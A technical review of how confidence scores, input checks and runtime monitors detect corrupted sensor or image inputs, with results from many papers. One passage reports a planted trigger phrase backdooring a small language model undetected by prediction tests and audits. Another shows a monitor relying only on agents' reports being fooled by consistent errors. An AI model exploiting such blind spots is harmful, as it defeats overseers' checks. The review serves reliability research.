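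Past readings can also help reveal a broken thermometer. If the room's temperature changed at random every hour, a working thermometer would show the same value ten hours in a row only about once in two million tries. But past readings wouldn't reveal that a working thermometer was in the wrong room.

Real faults usually affect far fewer than half of readings. If 1% of readings come from a stuck thermometer, a test that never raises an alarm is wrong only 1% of the time, and Nielsen's general formula shows that no test on a single reading can do better. With the second thermometer, the lowest error rate is 0.2%.

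*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same kind of limit applies to detecting wrong answers. For any rule that accepts or rejects the model's answer based on the input, the share of right answers rejected plus the share of wrong answers accepted is at least 1 − TV, where TV is now measured between the inputs the model gets right and those it gets wrong. The best rule rejects an answer when the true probability of an error, given the input, is above a threshold.

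In the thermometer example, suppose again that 1% of readings come from a stuck thermometer, and that the model reports each reading as the room's temperature. A stuck reading is wrong 80% of the time, so the model is wrong 0.8% of the time, whichever value it receives. The ideal confidence is therefore 99.2% for every answer, including the wrong ones. That confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't flag the wrong answers because the model lacks the information to tell which readings are wrong.

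In practice nobody knows the true probability of an error. Granese and colleagues estimate it from the model's softmax probabilities and prove that the estimate is close if those probabilities are close to the true ones. The softmax probabilities may not be close to the true ones when the input is corrupted, and then the proof doesn't guarantee a close estimate.

The argument has two limits. It applies equally to a confidence score and an input check if both receive the same data, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It is also weak when the corruption is obvious. Very dark photographs are easy to tell from ordinary ones, so their TV is close to 1 and a simple brightness check could catch nearly all of them. The bound can't explain why the model Ferdous tested was still so confident on such photographs, because that depends on how a model arrives at its confidence.

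### What a single number leaves out

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) examine maximum class probability, a measure of confidence, in several image classifiers. One of them, ViT-B/16, represents each image as 768 numbers, called features, just before its final layer. The final layer turns these features into scores for 1,000 classes, and the confidence comes from those scores.

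For any given picture, a small change to the features raises the confidence fastest in one direction. A small change at right angles to that direction leaves the confidence almost the same, just as walking at right angles to the steepest direction on a hillside keeps you level. In a space of 768 features, there are 767 independent directions at right angles to the steepest one. If a corruption moves the features mainly in those directions, the confidence will hardly change.

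This is true only of small changes, and the steepest direction differs from picture to picture. It is also true of any score that consists of a single number, including a perfect one and the one that Shin and Kim propose. A good score should ignore most changes to the features, because most of them have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. The geometry shows that maximum class probability could be missing something useful, but only an experiment can show whether it is. Shin and Kim acknowledge this and designed a detector, CANARY, to find out. It works in four steps:

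1. Take the features of the training pictures that the network classified correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most.
2. Remove those directions from the features of a new picture. What remains is the projected residual, *r* = (*I* − *VV*ᵀ)(*φ* − *μ*). Here *φ* is the new picture's features, *μ* is the average over the training pictures, and the columns of *V* are the 512 directions.
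3. Among the correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class, find the one whose residual is the 100th nearest to *r*, and measure the distance to it. A large distance means that the picture is unusual for that class.
4. Convert this distance and the maximum class probability to percentiles, using correctly classified validation pictures, and combine the two. The weight on class probability, tuned on clean pictures, was between 0.70 and 0.95.

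Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each, 385 in all. The conditions were 15 synthetic corruptions at five severities each, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find difficult, and a set of drawings and other renditions. They scored each detector by its selective risk across all levels of coverage, adjusted for the network's accuracy. CANARY matched or beat maximum class probability in 382 of the 385 conditions and was negligibly worse in the other three.

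The improvements were small, though. The table gives the mean error-detection AUROC over the 77 conditions for three of the networks.

| Network | Maximum class probability | CANARY |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.841 |

The gains were largest on the natural photographs and renditions and smaller on synthetic corruptions such as blur and noise. A score that gives class probability most of the weight is unlikely to do much worse than class probability alone, which makes the consistency less surprising.

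Other results in the same study suggest that the 767 ignored directions contain little that helps predict errors. A detector that used nearest-neighbour distance in the full feature space had an AUROC of 0.494 on ViT-B/16, no better than chance. When Shin and Kim used the residual alone, comparing a picture with its predicted class instead of with all the training pictures improved the AUROC by 0.056. When they combined the residual with class probability, the same change improved the AUROC by only about 0.002, so most of what the comparison added was already in the class probability.

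The projection in CANARY has the same form as a parity-space residual: (*I* − *VV*ᵀ)*V* = 0, just as *WH* = 0 for the altimeters. But *H* describes how separate sensors measure the same height, while *V* describes only how one network's features usually vary, so CANARY has no second measurement to compare against. If a corrupted picture produces features typical of the wrong class, the residual looks normal, which Shin and Kim list as a limitation. A network would also compute the same features, and so the same residual, from the stuck thermometer's reading as from an identical reading by a healthy thermometer.

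### Confidence far from the training data

A corrupted input can also be very unlike anything in the training data. For a common type of network, confidence on such inputs can rise to nearly 100%.

A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses the fact that such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, within each of which every class score follows a linear formula. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many. Each class score then changes linearly with α, so the gap between the score with the largest slope and the others keeps growing, and softmax turns that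 gap into a probability that approaches 1.

For example, suppose a network has two classes whose scores in the last region are 0.5α and 0.3α. At α = 10, the scores are 5 and 3, and the confidence is 88%. At α = 50, they are 25 and 15, and the confidence is 99.995%. A common form of recalibration divides all scores by the same constant, but a larger α still brings the confidence just as high.

Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical slopes in every direction within a region. They consider that condition very weak for a normally trained network. A broken sensor that sends 9,999 instead of 20 could therefore make a model more confident.

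The more restrictive assumption is that inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Darkening a photograph moves its pixel values towards zero, a case they do not analyse. The theorem also does not cover transformers such as ViT-B/16, which are not piecewise linear. Where it does apply, a range check can easily solve the problem without the model, for example by rejecting a reading of 9,999.

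High confidence far from the training data is avoidable. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Far from all of them, every score is close to zero, so each of ten classes gets a probability of about 10%. Hein and colleagues also prove this, and they call finding a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks an important open problem.

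### How many corrupted channels a system can tolerate

Adding sensors helps only if enough of them stay uncorrupted. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows how many are enough when corrupted sensors can report anything. A system can always recover its true state despite *q* corrupted sensors if and only if removing any 2*q* sensors would still leave enough readings to determine that state. This property is called 2*q*-sparse observability.

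To tolerate *q* corrupted readings from identical altimeters, at least one altimeter must be left after removing 2*q*. Three or four altimeters can therefore tolerate one corrupted reading, and five can tolerate two. Four cannot tolerate two because, if two altimeters read 1,000 m and two read 1,300 m, either pair could be wrong and both heights fit the readings equally well. In general, two states can be confused if they would produce different readings on at most 2*q* sensors, because faults in half of those sensors would explain the readings under one state, and faults in the other half would explain them under the other. Detecting that something is wrong is easier, because the remaining readings only have to determine the state after any *q* sensors are removed.

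The sensors need not all measure the same thing. Fawzi and colleagues also count a sensor if its readings would show a difference between two states only after some time. They prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate corruption of just under half their sensors, the maximum possible, after taking as many successive sets of readings as they have state variables.

The result assumes a linear system, an exact model of it, no measurement noise and a fixed set of corrupted sensors. It is also a worst-case result. Ordinary faults rarely produce arbitrary readings, so a system may handle more of them if its designers know how its sensors tend to fail.

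A confidence score doesn't count as an extra sensor, so a model with one camera can't tolerate that camera being corrupted. Using an ensemble of models with the same camera doesn't change this.

### Monitors that switch to a safe controller

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) extends the result to safety monitors. In the mobile phone network it describes, a learned controller balances the load between cells. This controller is unverified, so a monitor watches the load and hands control to a simpler, verified controller if the load leaves a set range. Some of the measurements come from users' phones, which an attacker may control, while base stations calculate others.

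Al-Eryani proves that a monitor that waits until the load has left the range can guarantee safety against *q* corrupted channels if and only if the system is 2*q*-sparse observable. This holds when there is no measurement noise and no switching delay. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. The "only if" half also assumes that the learned controller can push the network into the states the monitor can't detect. The controller couldn't do this in 5 of the 14 configurations Al-Eryani tested.

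A more cautious monitor doesn't need sparse observability. It hands over control whenever any state that fits the readings would be unsafe. With no noise, this always keeps the network safe, but it may keep interrupting a controller that is working well, like a selective predictor that abstains on most of its inputs. Sparse observability therefore determines whether a monitor can keep the network safe without needless interruptions.

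In Al-Eryani's main example, a ring of six cells with eight measurement channels, the monitor could tolerate only one corrupted channel. Almost any other linear system with eight channels could tolerate three, but the symmetry of the ring makes some states hard to tell apart. A model of the ring fitted to data wrongly indicated that the monitor could tolerate three, because small fitting errors broke the symmetry. Engineers therefore need to check how strongly the measurements determine the state, not only whether they do.

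Two changes would let the monitor tolerate more corrupted channels. One is to have it determine only the facts that matter for safety. If the safety rule concerned only the total load on the network, the ring could tolerate three corrupted channels. The other is to add measurements that an attacker can't influence. The ring had six channels based on phone data and two trusted counters inside the base stations. With a third trusted counter, the monitor could tolerate all six phone channels being corrupted, because the three counters would be enough to determine the state.

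The other extreme is a monitor that takes no measurements of its own and reads only messages from the agents it monitors. Al-Eryani shows that its tolerance is zero. The proof is short because it assumes that an attacker can influence everything the monitor reads.

Al-Eryani also simulated such a monitor. It gave each of five agents a trust score between 0 and 1, based on how well the agent's reports matched what the others expected. When only one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But the monitor failed when the agents honestly reported what they had inferred from corrupted measurements. Their errors were consistent with each other, so no score fell below 0.48, even though the network had left its safe range. The proof does not cover an agent with access to a trustworthy measurement.

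### Can tests of a model's predictions be enough?

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue more broadly, in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, that no test of a model's predictions can establish that the model is trustworthy, and that testers also need evidence of how it reaches its decisions. They base this on what they call a separation theorem.

The proof compares two models that are identical except that the second gives weight to an extra input. This input is zero in every test case, so the weight has no effect. Both models make the same predictions with the same confidence, so any measure based on those predictions, such as accuracy or calibration error, must be the same for both. After deployment, the extra input is sometimes nonzero, which changes the second model's answers and makes them less accurate. In a demonstration, accuracy fell from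 0.82 to 0.41.

The proof is correct, but it covers only tests carried out before deployment, as Shakhovska and colleagues make clear. Once the model is in use, a simple check could flag any nonzero value of the extra input without access to the model's weights. The model's confidence might also change, because the extra weight alters its scores. The theorem therefore doesn't show that confidence misses corrupted inputs in a running system.

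The theorem also assumes that testers use only inputs like those in the original test set. A tester who set the extra input to 1 could find the difference from the predictions alone. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a model against this kind of failure if its weights are inaccessible, as with many commercial models. This conclusion holds only if testers can't choose their own inputs. Finding the right input among billions may be very hard, but the theorem doesn't address that difficulty.

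Another problem is that a weight on an unused input isn't necessarily a defect. Suppose the extra input is a smoke detector that stays at zero throughout testing. A fire alarm that gives it no weight would pass every test and then fail in a fire. Shakhovska and colleagues measure the quality of a model's explanation by comparing it with a reference, which in the proof is the model they already know to be reliable. In practice, testers would need some other way to learn which inputs a model should use.

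Even a check with access to the model's workings can miss the corruption. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on data in which a fifth of the examples of one class contained a planted phrase. Adding the phrase to new texts produced the attacker's chosen answer 99% of the time, compared with 39% for a model trained without it. Tests of the model's predictions on clean text showed almost no change. An audit of which words influenced those predictions also missed the problem, because the clean text never contained the phrase. Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a limit of their method.

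The part of the theorem that still holds is useful for judging confidence scores. Excellent calibration and AUROC on clean data can't alone establish that a model's confidence will fall when a sensor fails.

### When confidence can work

A model's confidence can reveal a corrupted input only if the corruption leaves a visible trace and the model has learned to lower its confidence when it encounters that trace. The stuck thermometer leaves no trace in the current reading. More training would not help a model that receives only that reading, because 99.2% is already the right confidence. Dark photographs do show a trace, but the model that Ferdous tested had not learned to lower its confidence in response.

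Shakhovska and colleagues found the same gap in another experiment, which predicted which Reddit posts about climate would get a strong response. They used one classifier for the text and another for data about the author and community. When they corrupted the text, averaging the two classifiers gave an error rate of 0.45. Giving more weight to the more confident classifier did not reduce it, because the text classifier was now confidently wrong. The error rate fell to 0.31 when they based the weights partly on how far each classifier's inputs had drifted from normal, which showed that the data contained signs of corruption that confidence had missed. In a similar test on a Ukrainian news channel, no weighting helped when the only reliable source, the text, was the one corrupted.

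Training can teach a model to be less confident when corruption leaves a visible trace in the input. Hein and colleagues made half of every training batch noise images and penalised the network for being confident about them. This lowered its confidence on noise and on unrelated kinds of pictures that were not in its training data, while its accuracy on the original task stayed similar. But the network could still be very confident about images that differed only slightly from the noise images. Hein and colleagues therefore developed a second version, which searches near each noise image for the image that makes the network most confident and penalises its confidence on that image.

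If a model had equally low confidence on every dark photograph, its confidence would still not show which ones it got wrong. For that, its confidence has to depend on how much useful detail is left in each photograph. One way to teach this is to train the model on photographs darkened by different amounts and labeled with the correct answers.

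## Experiments on abstention with corrupted images

When corruption is visible in an image, researchers can measure how well a model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. In the standard experiment, they start with a classifier trained on clean images and a fixed method for computing its confidence. They then corrupt the test images at increasingly severe levels and record how accuracy changes as the classifier abstains more often.

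Most of these experiments use two collections that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted copies of 10,000 small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted copies of photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual tests cover 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. Each corrupted image keeps the correct label of the original.

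An accuracy-coverage curve shows how accurate a model's answers are when only the most confident share *c* is accepted, for every value of *c*. Accuracy rises as the coverage *c* falls if the confidence score is useful, but the curve is flat if the score is uninformative.

### The best any ranking can do

The curve reaches its upper limit, the perfect-ordering bound, when the score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the model is right on a share *a* of all pictures, accuracy at this bound is 100% up to coverage *a*. Beyond that, only wrong answers are left to add, so accuracy at coverage *c* is *a*/*c*.

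Suppose corruption cuts accuracy to 60% and the system still answers 80% of its inputs. Out of 100 images, it answers 80 and can get at most 60 right, so at least 25% of its answers are wrong. If its confidence scores were uninformative, 40% would be wrong. Better scores can lower the error rate from 40% towards 25%, but going below 25% requires the system to abstain more often.

The same formula gives the maximum coverage for a target accuracy. To keep accuracy at 95% when the model is right on only 60% of pictures, the system can answer at most 0.60/0.95, or 63%, of them.

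### A threshold fixed on clean images

An accuracy-coverage curve doesn't show what a deployed system would do, because each point uses a confidence threshold chosen afterwards using the corrupted images. A deployed system usually keeps the threshold its designers set on clean images. The invented figures below show what can happen to 1,000 images if the system answers only when its confidence is at least 90%.

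| | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures at 95% confidence | 800 (760 right) | 600 (420 right) |
| Pictures at 70% confidence | 200 (140 right) | 400 (180 right) |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Coverage | 80% | 60% |
| Selective risk | 5% | 30% |

When the images are corrupted, accuracy drops by 30 points but confidence drops by only 5. The system abstains twice as often, yet the error rate among its answers still rises sixfold. If its confidence had ranked the answers perfectly, the system could have answered 60% of the images without a mistake.

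Recalibrating on clean pictures wouldn't help here, because the confidence was already perfectly calibrated on them.

### Calibration as corruption gets worse

In an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested each under 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption increased.

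One of the methods they tested was temperature scaling, the most common form of recalibration. It divides all the raw scores by a constant *T*, the temperature, chosen on clean pictures. Calibration error was low on clean and mildly corrupted pictures but rose considerably as the corruption became more severe. Temperature scaling still did better than no recalibration.

An ensemble of ten networks had the highest accuracy on corrupted pictures and the lowest calibration error at the higher severities. The extra computing capacity doesn't seem to explain this, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or heavy corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit. The members may misclassify a corrupted picture in different ways, so that averaging their predictions lowers the confidence. Averaging can't reveal a mistake that all the members share.

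Ovadia and colleagues also found that results on clean data can be a poor guide to choosing a method. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a range of values for each weight had the worst accuracy on the ordinary test set, but it gave the most accurate probabilities when they rotated or shifted the digits a long way.

These results are mainly about calibration, which doesn't settle whether wrong answers get lower confidence scores than right ones. Some evidence on that comes from tests on blurred images, where ensembles' high-confidence answers were right more often than those of most other methods.

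### Five causes of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot study the ranking directly. They define the selective-classification gap as the perfect-ordering bound minus the accuracy the system actually achieves at the same coverage. In the invented example, the gap on corrupted pictures is 100% − 70%, or 30 points. They attribute the gap to five causes:

- **Bayes noise:** the picture doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer.
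- **Approximation error:** the model is too limited to find the best answer.
- **Ranking error:** the score accepts the wrong pictures. The size of this term is the accuracy lost compared with accepting the pictures the model is most likely to get right.
- **Statistical noise:** the test set is finite. This term shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* test pictures.
- **Remaining slack:** training stopped short of the best solution, or the test data differ from the training data.

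Corruption formally belongs to the last cause, but it can also act through the others. For instance, heavy blur removes information, which adds Bayes noise that no score can overcome.

Rabanser and Papernot tested the first two causes on clean images. Larger networks had smaller gaps on photographs of cars and on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. At a given coverage, models were less accurate on the images whose labels people disagreed about most.

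The five terms are meant to add up to an upper limit on the gap, but the printed formula for approximation error needs a correction. For two classes, 0 and 1, it compares the model's chance of being right with the probability of class 1, so it is zero for a model that always answers 1, however often that is wrong. If every picture had a 40% chance of belonging to class 1, this model's gap at 40% coverage would be 60 points, but the printed terms would add up to only 40, even with unlimited test data. The inequality holds if the formula instead uses the best possible model's chance of being right as the comparison, which fits how Rabanser and Papernot describe the term. The first two terms then equal the error rate among accepted answers, which is never smaller than the gap, so the limit holds even without the ranking term. The decomposition is more useful as a list of things to check than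 as an exact breakdown of the gap.

To check for ranking error, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict the classifier's mistakes from the classifier's internal features. If the second network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information about those mistakes that the confidence doesn't reflect. On CIFAR-10, the second network gained almost no advantage during training. On CIFAR-100 and the car photographs, it gained a large advantage over maximum class probability but little over an ensemble.

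### Does temperature scaling change the ranking?

With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the pictures. With three or more it can, because the top probability depends on all the raw scores. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two pictures:

| Raw scores | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

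The first picture ranks higher at *T* = 1, and the second ranks higher at *T* = 3. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare because two pictures have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. In their tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced calibration error on all three networks but left the gap largely unchanged. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most.

The argument about isolated temperatures is weaker than it looks, because two pictures that have swapped places can stay swapped at every higher temperature. The important quantity is the number of pairs that swap between the old temperature and the new one, which is large in some networks.

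*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) tested 84 ImageNet classifiers on how well confidence ranks their predictions, using a normalised measure that is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, maximum class probability scored 0.44. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.35 when the temperature was chosen for calibration, as is usual, and to 0.20 when it was chosen to improve the ranking. For VGG16, an older network, neither temperature noticeably changed the score of 0.18.

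### How the gap grows under corruption

Rabanser and Papernot pooled all 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions at each severity level. As severity increased, the accuracy-coverage curve fell further below its own upper bound. The gap also widened on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for cancer detection, when the test images came from a different hospital. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs and that selective classifiers become overconfidently wrong. They plot the curves but give no figures for the gap.

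The gap also depends on the model's accuracy, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the score has become worse at ranking. At 50% coverage, a random ranking falls 10 points short of the bound if the model is right 90% of the time, and 40 points short if it is right 60% of the time.

Cattelan and Silva's normalised measure is meant to remove this effect. It also got worse on ImageNet-C, and on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. However, less accurate classifiers were already worse at ranking their answers on clean pictures, and the results under shift closely followed the same pattern. Cattelan and Silva therefore attribute the decline to the loss of accuracy rather than to a separate failure of the confidence score. Under either explanation, more of the answers an operator accepts are wrong at a time when the model is also wrong more often.

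### Repairing the score

Cattelan and Silva found that many poor rankings were easy to improve without retraining. Their best method subtracts the mean *μ* from the raw scores *z*, divides by a measure of their overall size, and uses the largest result as the confidence:

score = max (*z* − *μ*) / ‖*z* − *μ*‖ₚ

The size is the *p*-norm, which is calculated by raising the absolute value of each centred score to the power *p*, adding the results, and taking the *p*-th root. A larger *p* gives more weight to the largest scores. Cattelan and Silva chose *p* using 5,000 clean images, though fewer than 500 would have worked nearly as well.

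The method improved 58 of the 84 classifiers considerably. Before it was applied, no confidence threshold could bring EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate below 5%. Afterwards the network could answer 55% of clean pictures with an error rate of 2%. The networks that gained most tended to be underconfident on clean pictures, and Cattelan and Silva suspect that training methods that soften the labels are the cause.

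The repair also helped on corrupted images. A ResNet-50 classifier was right on 80.8% of clean images. The table shows its accuracy at each ImageNet-C severity level and the highest coverage, calculated from the bound, at which a perfect ranking could restore the clean accuracy.

| Corruption level | Accuracy | Highest coverage that allows 80.8% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.8% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 58.9% | 72.9% |
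| 3 | 49.8% | 61.6% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 46.9% |
| 5 | 26.5% | 32.8% |

At level 2, the system could match its clean accuracy while answering 52.3% of pictures if it used maximum class probability to decide which to answer, 55.9% with the best temperature, and 58.6% with the repaired score. The repair closed about 30% of the gap to the bound. These coverages assume a threshold that gives exactly the target accuracy on the corrupted pictures, and finding that threshold requires the correct labels.

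Cattelan and Silva did not test ensembles, citing the computation needed to run several networks and evidence that ensembles may help mainly because they are more accurate.

### Comparing right answers with past mistakes

A different approach starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. Let *p*c(*x*) be the probability density of picture *x* among those the model gets right, and *p*w(*x*) its density among those it gets wrong. For any given share of right answers rejected, the rule that accepts the fewest wrong answers is to accept only when the ratio *p*c(*x*)/*p*w(*x*) is above a threshold. Maximum class probability ranks pictures in the same order as this ratio if, for every picture, that probability equals the model's true chance of being right.

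The two densities are unknown, so *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) estimates their ratio from distances. Heng and Soh take the network's features for labelled training pictures and separate those it classified correctly from those it didn't. A new picture gets a high score if its features lie close to the first group and far from the second. They also combine this score with the margin between the network's two largest raw class scores.

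The experiments tested the scores on two classifiers: CLIP, which matches pictures to text, and EVA, a conventionally trained network. The table gives the selective risk, averaged over all coverage levels, on a mixed test set of clean ImageNet and ImageNet-C pictures.

| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 15.1% | 6.4% |
| Distance to the nearest class average | 17.6% | 6.8% |
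| The same distance, right answers against wrong ones | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| Margin between the two largest raw scores | 12.6% | 5.5% |
| Margin combined with right-against-wrong distance | 11.1% | 5.1% |

Ordinary distance from the training data did worse than maximum class probability. Distance became useful only when Heng and Soh compared the distance to right answers with the distance to past mistakes. But the margin alone, which needs no stored features, achieved well over half of the total improvement.

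Two things weaken these results as evidence about corruption. On clean pictures alone, the combined score cut CLIP's average risk from 9.1% to 4.1%, a proportionally larger improvement, which means that much of the benefit comes from fixing a score that was already poor without corruption. A score can also improve its result on the mixed test set just by separating corrupted pictures from clean ones.

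### Limits on risk

Better ranking still leaves the choice of threshold. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, sets it with a statistical guarantee and asks whether feature distance lets a system answer more often under the same limit on risk. The experiment used one network with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and set aside 1,000 labelled pictures to choose the threshold:

1. List 21 candidate thresholds for each score before looking at those labels.
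2. For each candidate, count the accepted pictures and the mistakes among them.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, strict enough that all 315 limits in the study hold at once with 95% probability.
4. Among the candidates whose limit is at most 5%, choose the one that accepts the most pictures.

One of the scores was entropy, which is high when the class probabilities are spread out. At the chosen threshold, 846 of the 1,000 pictures were accepted, and the model misclassified 15 of them (1.8%). The upper limit on the true error rate is 4.03%, because at that rate there would be only about a 1 in 6,300 chance of seeing so few mistakes.

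| Score | Error-detection AUROC | Coverage on test pictures | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.923 | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | 62.0% | 1.65% |
| Class probability, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 80.6% | 2.21% |

Adding distance made the ranking worse, especially among the most trusted answers. The top 5,000 answers contained 8 mistakes when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by all three signals combined. With only 250 labelled pictures, entropy still met the 5% limit at 71% coverage, but neither score that used distance met it at any threshold.

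This doesn't rule out better distance scores. Gogulapati measured distance only to the average of correctly classified pictures in the predicted class, without the comparison with past mistakes that helped Heng and Soh. CANARY gave most of the weight to class probability and made small gains, which also suggests that it matters how the two signals are combined.

ShiftGuard reports no results on corrupted images, and its guarantee requires future images to come from the same population as the labelled ones. Otherwise, the guarantee could fail badly. If corruption cut accuracy to 60% while coverage stayed at 84.8%, the perfect-ordering bound implies that at least 29% of the answers would be wrong, nearly six times the certified limit.

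### Abstaining when the confidence itself is doubtful

Sometimes the user needs a trustworthy probability more than a right answer. If a patient has a 30% risk of lung cancer, the answer "no cancer" is probably right, but the doctor still needs to know the risk. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) therefore train a separate network, the selector, to reject inputs for which the model's stated probability is likely to be wrong.

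Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate for scans from one machine and 20 points too low for scans from another. Rejecting the least confident predictions would remove scans from both machines. A selector that recognises scans from the second machine could reject only those, and the remaining probabilities would be accurate, even those close to 50%.

The selector receives the model's confidence and several measures of how unusual the input is. Fisch and colleagues trained it on clean pictures altered in many ways, such as by rotation or shearing. They penalised it when the model's confidence didn't match its accuracy on accepted pictures with similar confidence. They then tested it on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which contain corruptions not used in training. Across their tasks, calibration error averaged over all levels of coverage was typically 18% to 25% lower than with simpler rules,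 such as rejecting the least confident answers. On CIFAR-10-C, it fell substantially for all 15 types of corruption.

This is evidence that a picture can contain signs of unreliable confidence that aren't reflected in the confidence score, and that a selector can learn to recognise them without examples of the exact corruption. But the method selects for accurate confidence rather than correct answers. It may accept a picture with a 50% confidence score if the model is right about half the time at that score, so someone still has to read the probability and act on it.

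A test on lung scans from a new hospital showed another drawback of ordinary abstention. The model was usually most confident about low-risk patients, so rejecting its least confident predictions removed a disproportionate number of the patients who later developed cancer. The selector's rejections were less skewed toward these patients.

### Visible corruptions and convenient thresholds

All of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are synthetic, and they change how the picture looks. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about corrupted inputs that look normal, such as a frozen video frame or a clear photograph of the wrong object.

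Each test picture has only one type of corruption, even when the experiment pools 15 types, as Rabanser and Papernot's did. A car's camera may be used in rain and darkness with a dirty lens, and the result could be worse than the separate tests suggest.

Many of the thresholds would also be unavailable in practice. Cattelan and Silva's coverages for corrupted images depend on the correct labels. Fisch and colleagues set their coverage levels using the corrupted test images without labels, which is more realistic but still requires a batch of those images in advance. Holding coverage steady in this way can also be risky. If a system keeps adjusting its threshold to answer 80% of its inputs, and its accuracy across all inputs falls to 60%, at least a quarter of its answers will be wrong.

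## Experiments on monitors for cameras and physical sensors

Several recent experiments with runway cameras, car cameras and drones tested alternatives to a model's confidence. Another tested a network's own error estimates on a surgical force sensor.

### Two monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues compared an input check with a monitor on the model's own output. Their model, a small version of the widely used object detector YOLO, draws a box around the runway in a picture and gives the box a confidence score. They trained it on 6,410 computer-generated pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. Each test picture contained one runway, and the detector was counted as wrong if it missed the runway or placed the box too inaccurately. They then corrupted the test pictures with excess brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog or Gaussian noise,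 each at three severities.

The input check measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges. It rejects a picture if any of the four falls outside the range that covers nearly all the training pictures.

The output monitor checks the raw scores behind each box. Dario and colleagues collected these scores from correct detections in the training pictures, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose scores don't fit within any group's range. Unlike a confidence threshold, this technique, called box abstraction, can also reject detections with unusually high scores. The experiment didn't test a confidence threshold as a monitor, but the monitors were added to a detector that already discards boxes with a confidence below 0.695.

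The results use three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplified form that Dario and colleagues use, each is a share of all pictures:

- **Safety gain:** the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the picture.
- **Residual hazard:** the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the picture.
- **Availability cost:** the detector is right and the monitor rejects the picture.

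The detector's error rate is the sum of gain and hazard. The share of pictures rejected is the sum of gain and cost, so coverage is 1 minus that share, and selective risk is hazard divided by coverage. In their general form, the measures compare expected harm and progress with and without the monitor, so they can count a needless rejection as dangerous, for instance if it makes a car brake hard on a motorway.

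| Pictures | Hazard, no monitor | Hazard, input check | Cost, input check | Hazard, output monitor | Cost, output monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.2% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Fog, strongest | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

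Under the strongest noise, the input check rejected every picture, since its gain of 81.6% and cost of 18.4% add up to 100%. This is why it left no undetected errors, while the output monitor left 76.9%. The check also rejected everything under medium noise, the strongest brightness, and medium and strong defocus blur. Rejecting everything is reasonable when four answers in five are wrong, but under medium defocus blur the detector was still right 58% of the time.

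Under the strongest noise, the output monitor rejected 46% of the right answers and only 6% of the wrong ones, which is worse than rejecting at random. The likely reason is that the detector often found no runway, which left the monitor no box to examine. If so, a simpler rule could have caught many of these errors by treating a missing detection as a failure whenever the aircraft's position means that a runway should be in view.

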